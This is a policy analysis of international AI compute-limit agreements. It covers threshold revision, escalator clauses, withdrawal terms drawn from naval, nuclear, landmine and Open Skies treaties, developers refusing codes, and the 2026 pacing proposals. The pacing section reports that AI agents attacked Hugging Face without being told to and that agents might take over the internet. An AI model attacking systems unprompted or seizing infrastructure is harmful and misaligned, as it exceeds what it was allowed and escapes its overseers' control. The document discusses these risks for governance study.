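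A regulator or technical body can act sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The European Parliament or the EU's governments normally have three months to object. In the MIRI draft, the agreement's technical body can update most definitions, including the FLOP thresholds, but either the United States or China can veto a change. In an emergency, the body's director-general can change a threshold immediately. The change needs the Council's approval to last more than 30 days, and the Council can object to it sooner.

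| Who decides | Shortest usual delay | How much looser the limit gets at threefold gains | At sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's director-general, in an emergency | None | Not at all | Not at all |
| European Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Two-thirds of the parties, as under the Montreal Protocol | 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |
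| All Council members, at a three-yearly review | Up to 36 months | 27 times | 216 times |

A 30-day emergency rule suits a sudden discovery, such as a published method that cuts the cost of training tenfold. Governments can check the claim while the lower limit is already in force. But if the Council needs consensus to keep the lower limit, one superpower can make it lapse by not agreeing. Drafters could instead keep the lower limit in force until the Council votes to cancel it, but a cautious government might then refuse to join for fear that officials would close down its industry.

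An official who can lower the compute limit alone should not be able to raise it alone. If members lower the limit unnecessarily, they lose some time and useful models, but they can't undo a dangerous training run that a mistaken increase allowed. Routine testing can guide reductions, while raising the limit in response to an outsider needs separate evidence and a separate decision.

### A possible AI escalator clause

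The naval trigger compared an outsider's ship with the members' limit. A similar trigger would not work with a compute limit as low as MIRI's. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that much compute by 2025, so the trigger would be met from the first day if the United States or China stayed out. A better trigger is how soon the outsider could overtake the members. In Gan's example, where catch-up time is twelve months, members that needed two months to restart and wanted one month in reserve would act in month nine.

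An AI clause could differ from the naval one in these ways, with illustrative numbers:

| | 1936 treaty | Possible AI clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outsider authorizes, builds or acquires an oversized ship | An outsider could overtake members within their restart time plus one month |
| Evidence | Each member states its own reasons | Two independent kinds of evidence, and a panel that puts the probability above 50% |
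| Size of change | As much as each member thinks necessary, after consultation | As much as restores the one-month reserve, up to three times the current limit, for one jointly supervised run |
| Return | None before the treaty expires at the end of 1942 | After 180 days, unless the panel confirms the trigger again |

The panel would have ten days to decide and would exclude citizens of the state that asked for the increase. Members would allow a single supervised run because several separate runs would increase the danger.

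The limit would keep falling as algorithms improved. If it had fallen to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, a threefold increase would bring it to 3.3 × 10²³. This is below the original 10²⁴, but with the better algorithms, a training run of that size would be as effective as one of 3 × 10²⁴ at the start.

The limit would return to its old level automatically, but the members would still have the new model. They would need to agree in advance whether developers could keep using it, especially for AI research. Without a cap on repeated increases, the limit would simply rise with the outsider's progress. If the outsider kept advancing and the panel approved a further threefold increase every 180 days, the limit would be 729 times higher after six increases, or about three years, before any reduction for algorithmic progress. The clause could allow two increases and then require all members to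 approve any more.

### False alarms and members who want to resume

A panel might look for a sudden acceleration in the outsider's published models. Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but on average it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations without one. They recommend using the method only to prompt further investigation.

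Suppose the chance that the outsider has accelerated is 10 per cent and the method detects 90 per cent of real cases. Only 21 per cent of its alarms would be correct, too few to justify raising the compute limit. A second, independent sign, such as unusual chip deliveries, might appear in 80 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of the others. If the alarm and the second sign both appeared, the probability that the outsider had accelerated would rise to 68 per cent, and the panel could approve an increase.

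Demanding strong evidence can also delay a justified response. Japan was building an oversized ship in 1938, but the members lacked convincing evidence of it, and a strict panel might have made them wait. Their estimates were also too low. Most foreign naval attachés in Tokyo put the new ships at about 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns, according to NavWeaps, and American naval intelligence still listed the *Yamato* at 40,000 tons in August 1944. An AI panel could similarly underestimate an outsider's secret models, so it should publish its estimate as a range and review it every month.

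The United States suggested treating Japan's refusal to answer as grounds for believing the reports. But a refusal is weak evidence if the outsider would have refused even with nothing to hide. Japan might have refused because it was avoiding naval agreements in general, and an AI outsider may likewise refuse every question on principle. If silence were enough, members could invoke the clause whenever they liked.

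Raising members' compute limit to keep up with an outsider can also prompt the outsider to build more. In its 1938 reply, Japan warned that it would have to change its own plans if the other powers built still more. Members could reduce this danger by telling the outsider what they had seen and offering to cancel the increase if the outsider let inspectors count its chips. In an urgent case, they might be able to wait only days for a reply.

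Some members may want an alarm to be true because it would let them resume training. The panel and the maximum increase make it harder to act on that motive, but a member could still create the evidence, for example by letting one of its companies train in an outsider's data centre. The clause should therefore exclude runs by members' companies and runs on chips that members supplied in breach of the agreement.

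A powerful member can also threaten to leave. According to Hull, the United States warned Britain in March 1938 that it might act alone if the talks dragged on. Britain and France then accepted a higher ceiling than Britain wanted. The largest developer in an AI coalition could bargain the same way. A treaty that already capped increases in the compute limit would strengthen the other members' position, because a government that wanted more would have to withdraw openly and lose access to their chips and inspection reports.

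## Withdrawal, expiry and what happened when major powers left treaties

A member that thinks the compute limit has become too dangerous to keep following can leave the agreement, and most treaties set out how. Progress by a capable state that never joined is a likely reason to leave. Drafters of a partial agreement therefore have to decide how quickly a member may leave, on what grounds, and what happens to its chips.

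### Why treaties let states leave

An exit clause makes joining less risky. Suppose a government sees an 80 per cent chance of gaining 3 from a compute limit and a 20 per cent chance of losing 15 because an outsider overtakes the members. Joining is worth −0.6 on average (0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 15), so the government stays out. If it could leave early enough to limit the loss to 5, joining would be worth 1.4.

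The same clause weakens the agreement once it is in force. Helfer (2005) warns in *Exiting Treaties* that states will leave too readily if leaving is easy, and that members who expect others to leave will invest less in complying. Suppose easier exit raised each of ten members' yearly chance of leaving from 1 to 5 per cent. If they decided independently, the chance that all ten were still members after five years would fall from 61 to 8 per cent. But very strict exit terms can keep states from joining, or lead members to break the rules without leaving.

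A state that leaves a treaty also loses some trust. The political scientist Averell Schmidt finds that the treaty's other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with that state in the seven years after it leaves. A government that believes its security is at stake would probably accept that loss.

A long notice period for withdrawal does not necessarily deter states from signing a treaty. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, though few agreements had them. Long notice protects each state from sudden departures by the others. But environmental damage usually builds up slowly, and a government facing a fast-moving AI rival might value a quick exit more.

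A long notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its terms delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor brought the country back after 107 days. This protection matters in the United States because a president may be able to leave a treaty without the Senate's consent, even though joining one requires it. The Congressional Research Service (2019) noted that the president could give notice of withdrawal from a missile treaty with Russia without consulting Congress.

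### Notice periods and grounds

Three nuclear treaties have almost the same grounds for withdrawal. They are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and New START, which from 2011 limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must explain what those events are, but nobody else has to agree. The table compares these treaties with two proposals for AI, one from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, and the other from the MIRI draft treaty:

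| | Duration | Notice | What a leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | Explain its reasons to all members and the UN Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | Explain its reasons to the other side |
| New START | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 3 months | Explain its reasons to the other side |
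| Finke's proposal | 5 years, with a possible extension of 2 | 4 months | Base its decision on extraordinary events |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Cite extraordinary events and give up its large chip clusters |

Finke gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because the United States was worried about missiles from states outside it. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, arguing that the treaty kept it from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. President Putin called this a mistake, but the treaty gave him no way to stop it. The day after the US withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered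 into force.

New START ended without either side withdrawing. The United States and Russia used its single extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An expiry date lets one government end an agreement by declining to negotiate a new one.

A partial agreement needs express terms on withdrawal, because without them members could dispute whether they had a right to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the parties consent or they meant to allow withdrawal. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that this might cover an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But drafters already expect that danger, so a member would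 struggle to call it unforeseen.

### A five-year agreement with four months' notice

Finke imagines that the NATO states and China accept a compute limit, while some less capable but still significant outsiders do not. No member can switch off another's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. During the agreement's five-year term, a new organization proposes "relaxation conditions", the tests that AI development must pass before members raise the limit. These must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If members cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

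Finke postpones these conditions because nobody yet knows how to write them. Members could ask a council of experts whether development had become safe, but they might not accept its judgment. They could require a model to withstand a fixed period of attempts to make it produce harmful output, but this would test only misuse. An absence of AI incidents would be easier to check, but someone who opposed a higher limit could stage an incident. The delay is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on limits two years later. The AI limit, however, would apply from the start.

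The fixed term gives developers time to prepare for its end. If their stocks of chips doubled every year, they would have 32 times as much compute after five years. The proposal also implies that every member must consent to an extension, so a single member could end the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a safer rule that let a majority of members extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. An AI agreement could copy that rule and still let outvoted states withdraw.

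Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how fast an outsider could catch up. In his scenario, an outsider that was well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the members' limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. Finke chooses four months so that members have time to stay ahead. A four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

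### Giving up the chips before leaving

The MIRI draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has far stricter exit terms. A state that leaves must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the others confirm that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a place or authority that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Even after it leaves, members may take action against any attempt to build superintelligence. MIRI did not readily find earlier withdrawal clauses that went this far.

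A powerful state would probably not obey the terms, because it would be leaving in the belief that its supreme interests were in danger and would want the chips to defend them. The United States or China would still be on the Council, so it could also veto any destination for its chips. MIRI concedes that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, as North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. Members could enforce the terms more easily against a small state that depended on them for chips and trade.

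MIRI also describes methods that rely less on the leaving state's cooperation:

- The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.
- Chips could require regular approval from several members to keep working.
- Members could keep important clusters in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

Each of these would give foreign governments power over a member's economy, so some states might refuse to join. The switches would also be useless against an outsider that never installed them.

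### If an outsider advances suddenly

The length of notice can decide whether a member has time to respond. Suppose an outsider starts building a data centre, and a member discovers this and gives notice one month later. Both need three months for a training run. The member prepares during its notice period and starts training as soon as it is free. To compare the effect of notice alone, suppose the member keeps its chips in every case:

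| | Data centre takes 4 months | Data centre takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider finishes training | Month 7 | Month 15 |
| Member with 4 months' notice finishes | Month 8 | Month 8 |
| Member with 12 months' notice finishes | Month 16 | Month 16 |

If the member must give four months' notice, it finishes one month after the faster outsider and seven months before the slower one. If it must give twelve, it finishes after both. Under MIRI's actual terms, it could not respond at all because it would have given up its chips.

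MIRI would have members stop the outsider rather than try to match it, but using force against a nuclear power would be very dangerous. Its Technical Governance Team expects that members with their own hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt they can stop a rival.

Finke's terms work better after a sudden advance because a member can respond without breaking the agreement, and the other members get four months' warning. But the response is to resume the training that the agreement was meant to restrain. An escalator clause is a better first response because it lets members raise their limit while keeping inspections.

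### The missile treaty and China's absence

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and built many such missiles. While the United States stayed in the treaty, it could not place its own on land in Asia, though it could still use missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

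In February 2019 the United States announced that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The Trump administration's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) justified the withdrawal by accusing Russia of secretly developing and deploying a missile the treaty prohibited. But Trump also noted that the treaty did not bind China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Washington Examiner's *Bolton dismisses Chinese complaints about leaving arms treaty with Russia* reports that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, treated the Russian violation as the immediate cause.

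The timing suggests that neither China's missiles nor Russia's violation was enough alone. The United States had stayed in the treaty for three decades without China, and for more than four years after first publicly accusing Russia of a violation in 2014. China's missiles made the treaty less valuable to Washington, and Russia's violation gave it a legal reason to leave. A change of president probably mattered too. After leaving, the United States first deployed a launcher abroad that the treaty would have banned in 2024, in the Philippines, which supports the view that China was an important part of the motive.

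The INF Treaty had two sides, and its limits ended when one of them, the United States, withdrew. Critics quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* had warned that withdrawal would remove every constraint on Russia's illegal missiles. For several years Russia said it would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned as long as the United States didn't either, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

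The notice period did little to delay the break. Under Article 15, the withdrawal took effect after six months, according to the American Society of International Law. But the United States suspended its obligations the day after the announcement, citing Russia's breach, and Russia soon did the same. A member of an AI agreement could likewise accuse another member of cheating and stop complying at once. It could not make that accusation against a state or developer outside the agreement, because an outsider has no obligations to breach.

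### The landmine ban and Russia's neighbours

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. It had more than 160 members in early 2025, but Russia had never joined, according to Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty over Russia’s military threat*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and Finland was due to follow on 10 January, according to the demining charity MAG. Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression* reports that Poland left on 20 February 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

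The five states that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention all joined between 2003 and 2012, when Russia was already outside it, so Russia's absence alone does not explain why they left. They began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025). In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, decided to stay, so governments facing the same outsider can reach different decisions.

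If the five European states had stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty, they would have lacked a weapon that Russia could use against them. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that leaving puts civilians at unnecessary risk. Withdrawal did not immediately supply the five with mines. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Poland had dismantled its stockpile by 2016, and that Lithuania and Finland were planning to start production. Members of an AI agreement that had closed their training programmes would face a similar delay after withdrawing, which would leave them less time to respond.

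About 160 states remain in the convention, and the exits have not spread far beyond Russia's neighbours. States in Africa or Latin America had no comparable reason to leave. A state or developer outside an AI agreement might have wider effects, because a dangerous model can reach distant countries through the internet.

### Open Skies without the United States and Russia

Members of the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over some areas, including Kaliningrad. After that, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but US allies could still fly over Russia. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their images with the United States. It considered their answers inadequate and left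 in December 2021.

This is the clearest of the four cases in which one exit helped cause another, because the American departure changed what Russia gained by staying. Even if the United States had stayed, Russia might have left later because of its poor relations with the West. The treaty remains in force among 32 states, whose observers still work together, but they have lost the right to fly over Russia, the country most of them most wanted to observe. An AI inspection system could likewise survive among middle powers after the United States and China left, yet cover little frontier training.

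### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and nuclear-armed outsiders

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept about 190 members even though India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and, Finke reports, is the only state to have used the treaty's exit clause.

Most members could stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at little risk because the weapons of states outside it did not threaten them directly. Japan and South Korea had more to fear, but the United States had promised to defend them. Polls in South Korea regularly find majority support for a national nuclear weapon, but its governments have kept to the treaty. In 2008 India gained access to civilian nuclear trade without joining, and no member left in response.

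The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. A compute limit would be more demanding for the leading states, because they would have to restrain their most advanced work. Members would also find it harder to promise each other protection from an outsider with much better AI, especially if the protecting member had stopped training. The treaty's long life shows that members can tolerate dangerous outsiders when they have another source of security, but it is weaker evidence that they would tolerate an outsider that was overtaking them.

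### Why these cases do not give a survival rate

The landmine, Open Skies and Non-Proliferation treaties are still in force, while the missile treaty has ended. This 75 per cent survival rate cannot be applied to agreements in general. These cases attract attention because a major power was absent or left, so they are not a representative sample. Even if the four treaties had been chosen at random, three survivors would be compatible with a true survival rate anywhere between about 19 and 99 per cent.

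Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 3.5 per cent had lost a member. Withdrawals were therefore concentrated in a small share of treaties, which suggests that states sometimes leave in groups. A compute limit would probably be less secure than these figures imply, because many treaties require much less of their members. The figures also exclude two-party agreements such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

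### Keeping one exit from causing the next

One departure can lead to others if each member will stay only while enough others do. Suppose one of ten members leaves. The second member will stay only if there are ten, the third only if there are nine, the fourth only if there are eight, and so on. Each exit then triggers the next until no members are left. If the third member were willing to stay with eight, the departures would stop after two. Members therefore need to reassure the state most likely to leave next, not every member.

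Consultation can help if a member is leaving because it has misjudged the outsider's progress. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members meet between 30 and 60 days after a state gives notice of withdrawal. They met in July 2020 after the United States gave notice, but it still left. An AI coalition would need to meet within days, share its evidence about the outsider and consider raising the limit for all members. A state may also give notice to get concessions. Helfer describes how the United States announced that it would leave an airline liability treaty, then withdrew the notice once it had won the changes it wanted.

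A member should be able to cancel its notice of withdrawal, but any later withdrawal should require a new, full notice period. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed that it had only one day left to wait.

Partial suspension would free a member from one obligation for a limited time while the others still applied. A member worried about an outsider might suspend its compute limit for six months but continue to report its training runs and admit inspectors. Russia did the opposite under New START in 2023, when it stopped inspections but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States therefore had to rely more on its own intelligence to check whether Russia was complying.

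The agreement should state when members may suspend it. Under the Ottawa Convention, a state at war cannot leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine could not leave when its neighbours did. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, and several members objected that the text did not allow suspension.

Staggered notice would end a leaving state's obligations at different times. The compute limit could stop applying after four months, as Finke proposes, but the state would have to keep admitting inspectors for twelve. The other members would know how quickly it was advancing and would have less reason to leave out of fear. A powerful state could still expel the inspectors, but it would give up much less by obeying this rule than by handing over its chips. Members could also require a gap between one exit and the next, though this would keep the second state bound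 by the compute limit while the first was training.

States that leave often come back if they can do so without humiliation. According to Helfer, Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All returned within a few years. The organizations treated them as having paused their participation, and returning states often paid part of the dues they had missed. By contrast, the United States told Russia in May 2021 that it would not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty. Russia, which had already announced that it intended to leave, gave formal notice the next month. An American return might have given it a reason to reconsider.

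An easy return can also make a state more willing to leave. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and left it again in January 2026. In an AI agreement, a state might leave, train a stronger model and return with its advantage intact. The coalition could readmit it on condition that it declared every training run it had carried out while away, opened its data centres to inspection and placed the new model under the members' rules. These conditions could not undo what the state had learnt, so readmission would work best for a state that returned before it had finished training.

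## When a developer refuses

A treaty binds companies only through their governments, so a coalition's options when a developer refuses depend on where the developer is. If it is in a member state, the government can put the compute limit into law, inspect the company's data centres, fine it and order it to stop a training run. If it is in a state outside the treaty, members can refuse to sell it chips, rent it computing power or let it into their markets. They can't restrict it further without its consent, and it can keep training with the computing power it already has.

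### Moving abroad and releasing the weights

A company can try to escape a member's law by moving to an outsider state, where members' inspectors would lose access to it. Its researchers can leave within weeks and it can copy its models in hours, but members can refuse to license the export of its chips. The company would then need new chips and somewhere to run them, and even the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build. Members can lengthen the delay by also requiring a licence to export model weights, so the company cannot legally resume training from a copy.

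A developer's threat to move may do more harm than actually moving. A government that fears losing its largest AI company may offer it an exemption, and companies in other member states will ask for the same. Governments can resist such threats more easily if all members pass the same rules, because a company then cannot escape them by moving to another member.

Releasing a model's weights is harder to undo. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Compressed to one byte per parameter, it can run on a single server with eight H100s, half the 16 that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside a registered site. Since no state can recall downloaded copies, a law on open weights has to apply before release, for example by requiring tests during training.

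### The European code that Meta refused

In Europe, a developer that refuses to cooperate must still obey the law. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes one way for developers of general-purpose models to fulfil their duties under the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and calls for their developers to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks and report serious incidents.

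OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts would harm innovation and called the copyright rules "over-reach".

The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, whether or not a company had signed the code. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, while Meta has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission warned that it might ask non-signatories for more information. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

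Refusing had few consequences in the first year, because the Commission could not fine model developers until 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had fined Meta or xAI under these rules, or that either had lost European customers by refusing. The case the Commission opened in January 2026 about xAI's model Grok concerned sexualized images on the social network X and relied on a different law, the Digital Services Act. If Meta never faces consequences for refusing the code, other companies will have less reason to sign the next one.

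An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by combining a binding limit with a voluntary code on how to prove compliance. A company could reject the code without weakening the limit. But this works only on companies that want to sell to members. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released three months before the EU's code, barred companies based in the EU from using the model directly, although Europeans could still use products built on it.

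### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers may relax their own safety policies if a rival refuses to match them. Companies write these policies themselves to set out which safeguards a model needs before they train or release it. Under the April 2025 version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

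In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, and now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a "significant lead" over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

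Clauses like OpenAI's can spread the effects of one developer's refusal. Suppose five developers each receive 200 dangerous requests. Four of them answer 1 per cent, or 2 requests each. The fifth has no safeguards and answers all 200, so the total is 208. If one of the four relaxes its safeguards and answers 10 per cent, it adds 18 answers, which increases the total by about 9 per cent. It might consider this too small to matter, and its safeguards would still be much better than the fifth developer's. But if all four reason this way, they add 72 answers, an increase of about 35 per cent.

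The companies have a point when people can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, because blocking their own users then achieves less. Their argument is weaker when the danger is that a model escapes control, since each poorly controlled model can cause another accident. Members could set a legal minimum for safeguards that applies whatever rivals do. California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a company can write an exception into its framework and use it without violating the framework. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a framework for the Californian law that is separate from its own policy.

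### Pledges that take effect together

A company that will not slow down alone can promise to slow down if enough others do. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a related promise from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI says it will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building human-level AI first. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether a rival shares OpenAI's values. A promise that depends on how many developers have slowed would be easier to check.

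Suppose five developers each state how many others must slow before they will:

| Developer | Others needed | If E refuses | If C and E refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Slows | Slows |
| B | 1 | Slows | Slows |
| C | 2 | Slows | Refuses |
| D | 3 | Slows | Continues |
| E | 4 | Refuses | Refuses |

If E refuses, the other four still slow down, because D has the three others it needs. If C refuses too, D has only two others and continues, so only A and B slow down. If A had required two others instead of one, it would also have continued, and B would not have slowed down alone.

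The conditional pledges have to take effect together, or each developer will wait for another to go first. An independent body could collect the pledges and start with a list of everyone who has made one. It would remove any developer whose condition is not met by those on the list, and repeat this until nobody else drops out. The remaining developers would begin on the same day, and the body would check that they had slowed.

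Conditional pledges protect a developer from slowing alone, but they don't stop free-riding. A developer benefits when others slow, whether or not it joins them, so it has reason to exaggerate how many others must slow before it will. Pledges that depend only on the number of participants also ignore differences between developers. If the developer with the most capable model stays out, the others may slow without restraining the one most likely to cause a disaster. They could make their pledges depend on that developer joining, but that would give it a veto.

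### The pacing proposals of September 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter that, according to the AI Futures Project, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

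Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it and said his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said he agreed, according to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Musk endorsed the call too, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from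 the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did only this could still use a dangerous model internally, including to build the next one.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. He therefore rejected a joint slowdown but accepted that a company might choose to delay its own model.

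Commercial interests help explain both sides. A column in The Brussels Times notes that a slowdown by American developers alone would handicap them, whereas one that also bound China would preserve their lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to go public, and an analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for its reputation for safety. These motives are a reason for someone other than the leading developers to set the pace, though they do not make the proposal wrong.

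### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, each company promises four kinds of oversight:

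- It monitors its models during training and use, including for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply while checking their models very differently. It also does not limit how fast they develop AI, which may be why Meta signed it after resisting Amodei's proposal.

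In November Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would apply to every frontier developer, including those that refuse to cooperate. The three texts differ most in how they treat a company that does not want to slow down:

| | September essay | White House accord | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators with access like an employee's | An external auditor or evaluator | Evaluators with access like an employee's, and compulsory tests |
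| Limit on pace | Developers and governments would agree on one | None | A waiting period and capability thresholds |
| If a company refuses | Regulation would cover it | No legal penalty | Regulators could block its training, internal use or releases |

The November proposal would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei also proposes controlling the overall pace by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent progress on safety, rather than by limiting compute. He has not suggested values for the thresholds.

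A waiting period would give a developer that ignored it a large advantage. Suppose developers use each model to build the next and finish a new one every four months. A 90-day wait could lengthen the interval to about seven months. Over two years, a developer that waited would finish three new models, while one that ignored the wait would finish six. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

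Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls the company's voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The delay is consistent with the February policy if Anthropic believes it is well ahead, but it does not show what the company would do if a rival caught up.

Developers have promised outside evaluation, but Thezvi, who supports it, thinks they are not giving evaluators all the access an employee has, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that opposes the pacing plan. That income gives Accenture a reason not to offend Anthropic.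 Under an agreement, the coalition could choose the evaluators and charge the developers for them.

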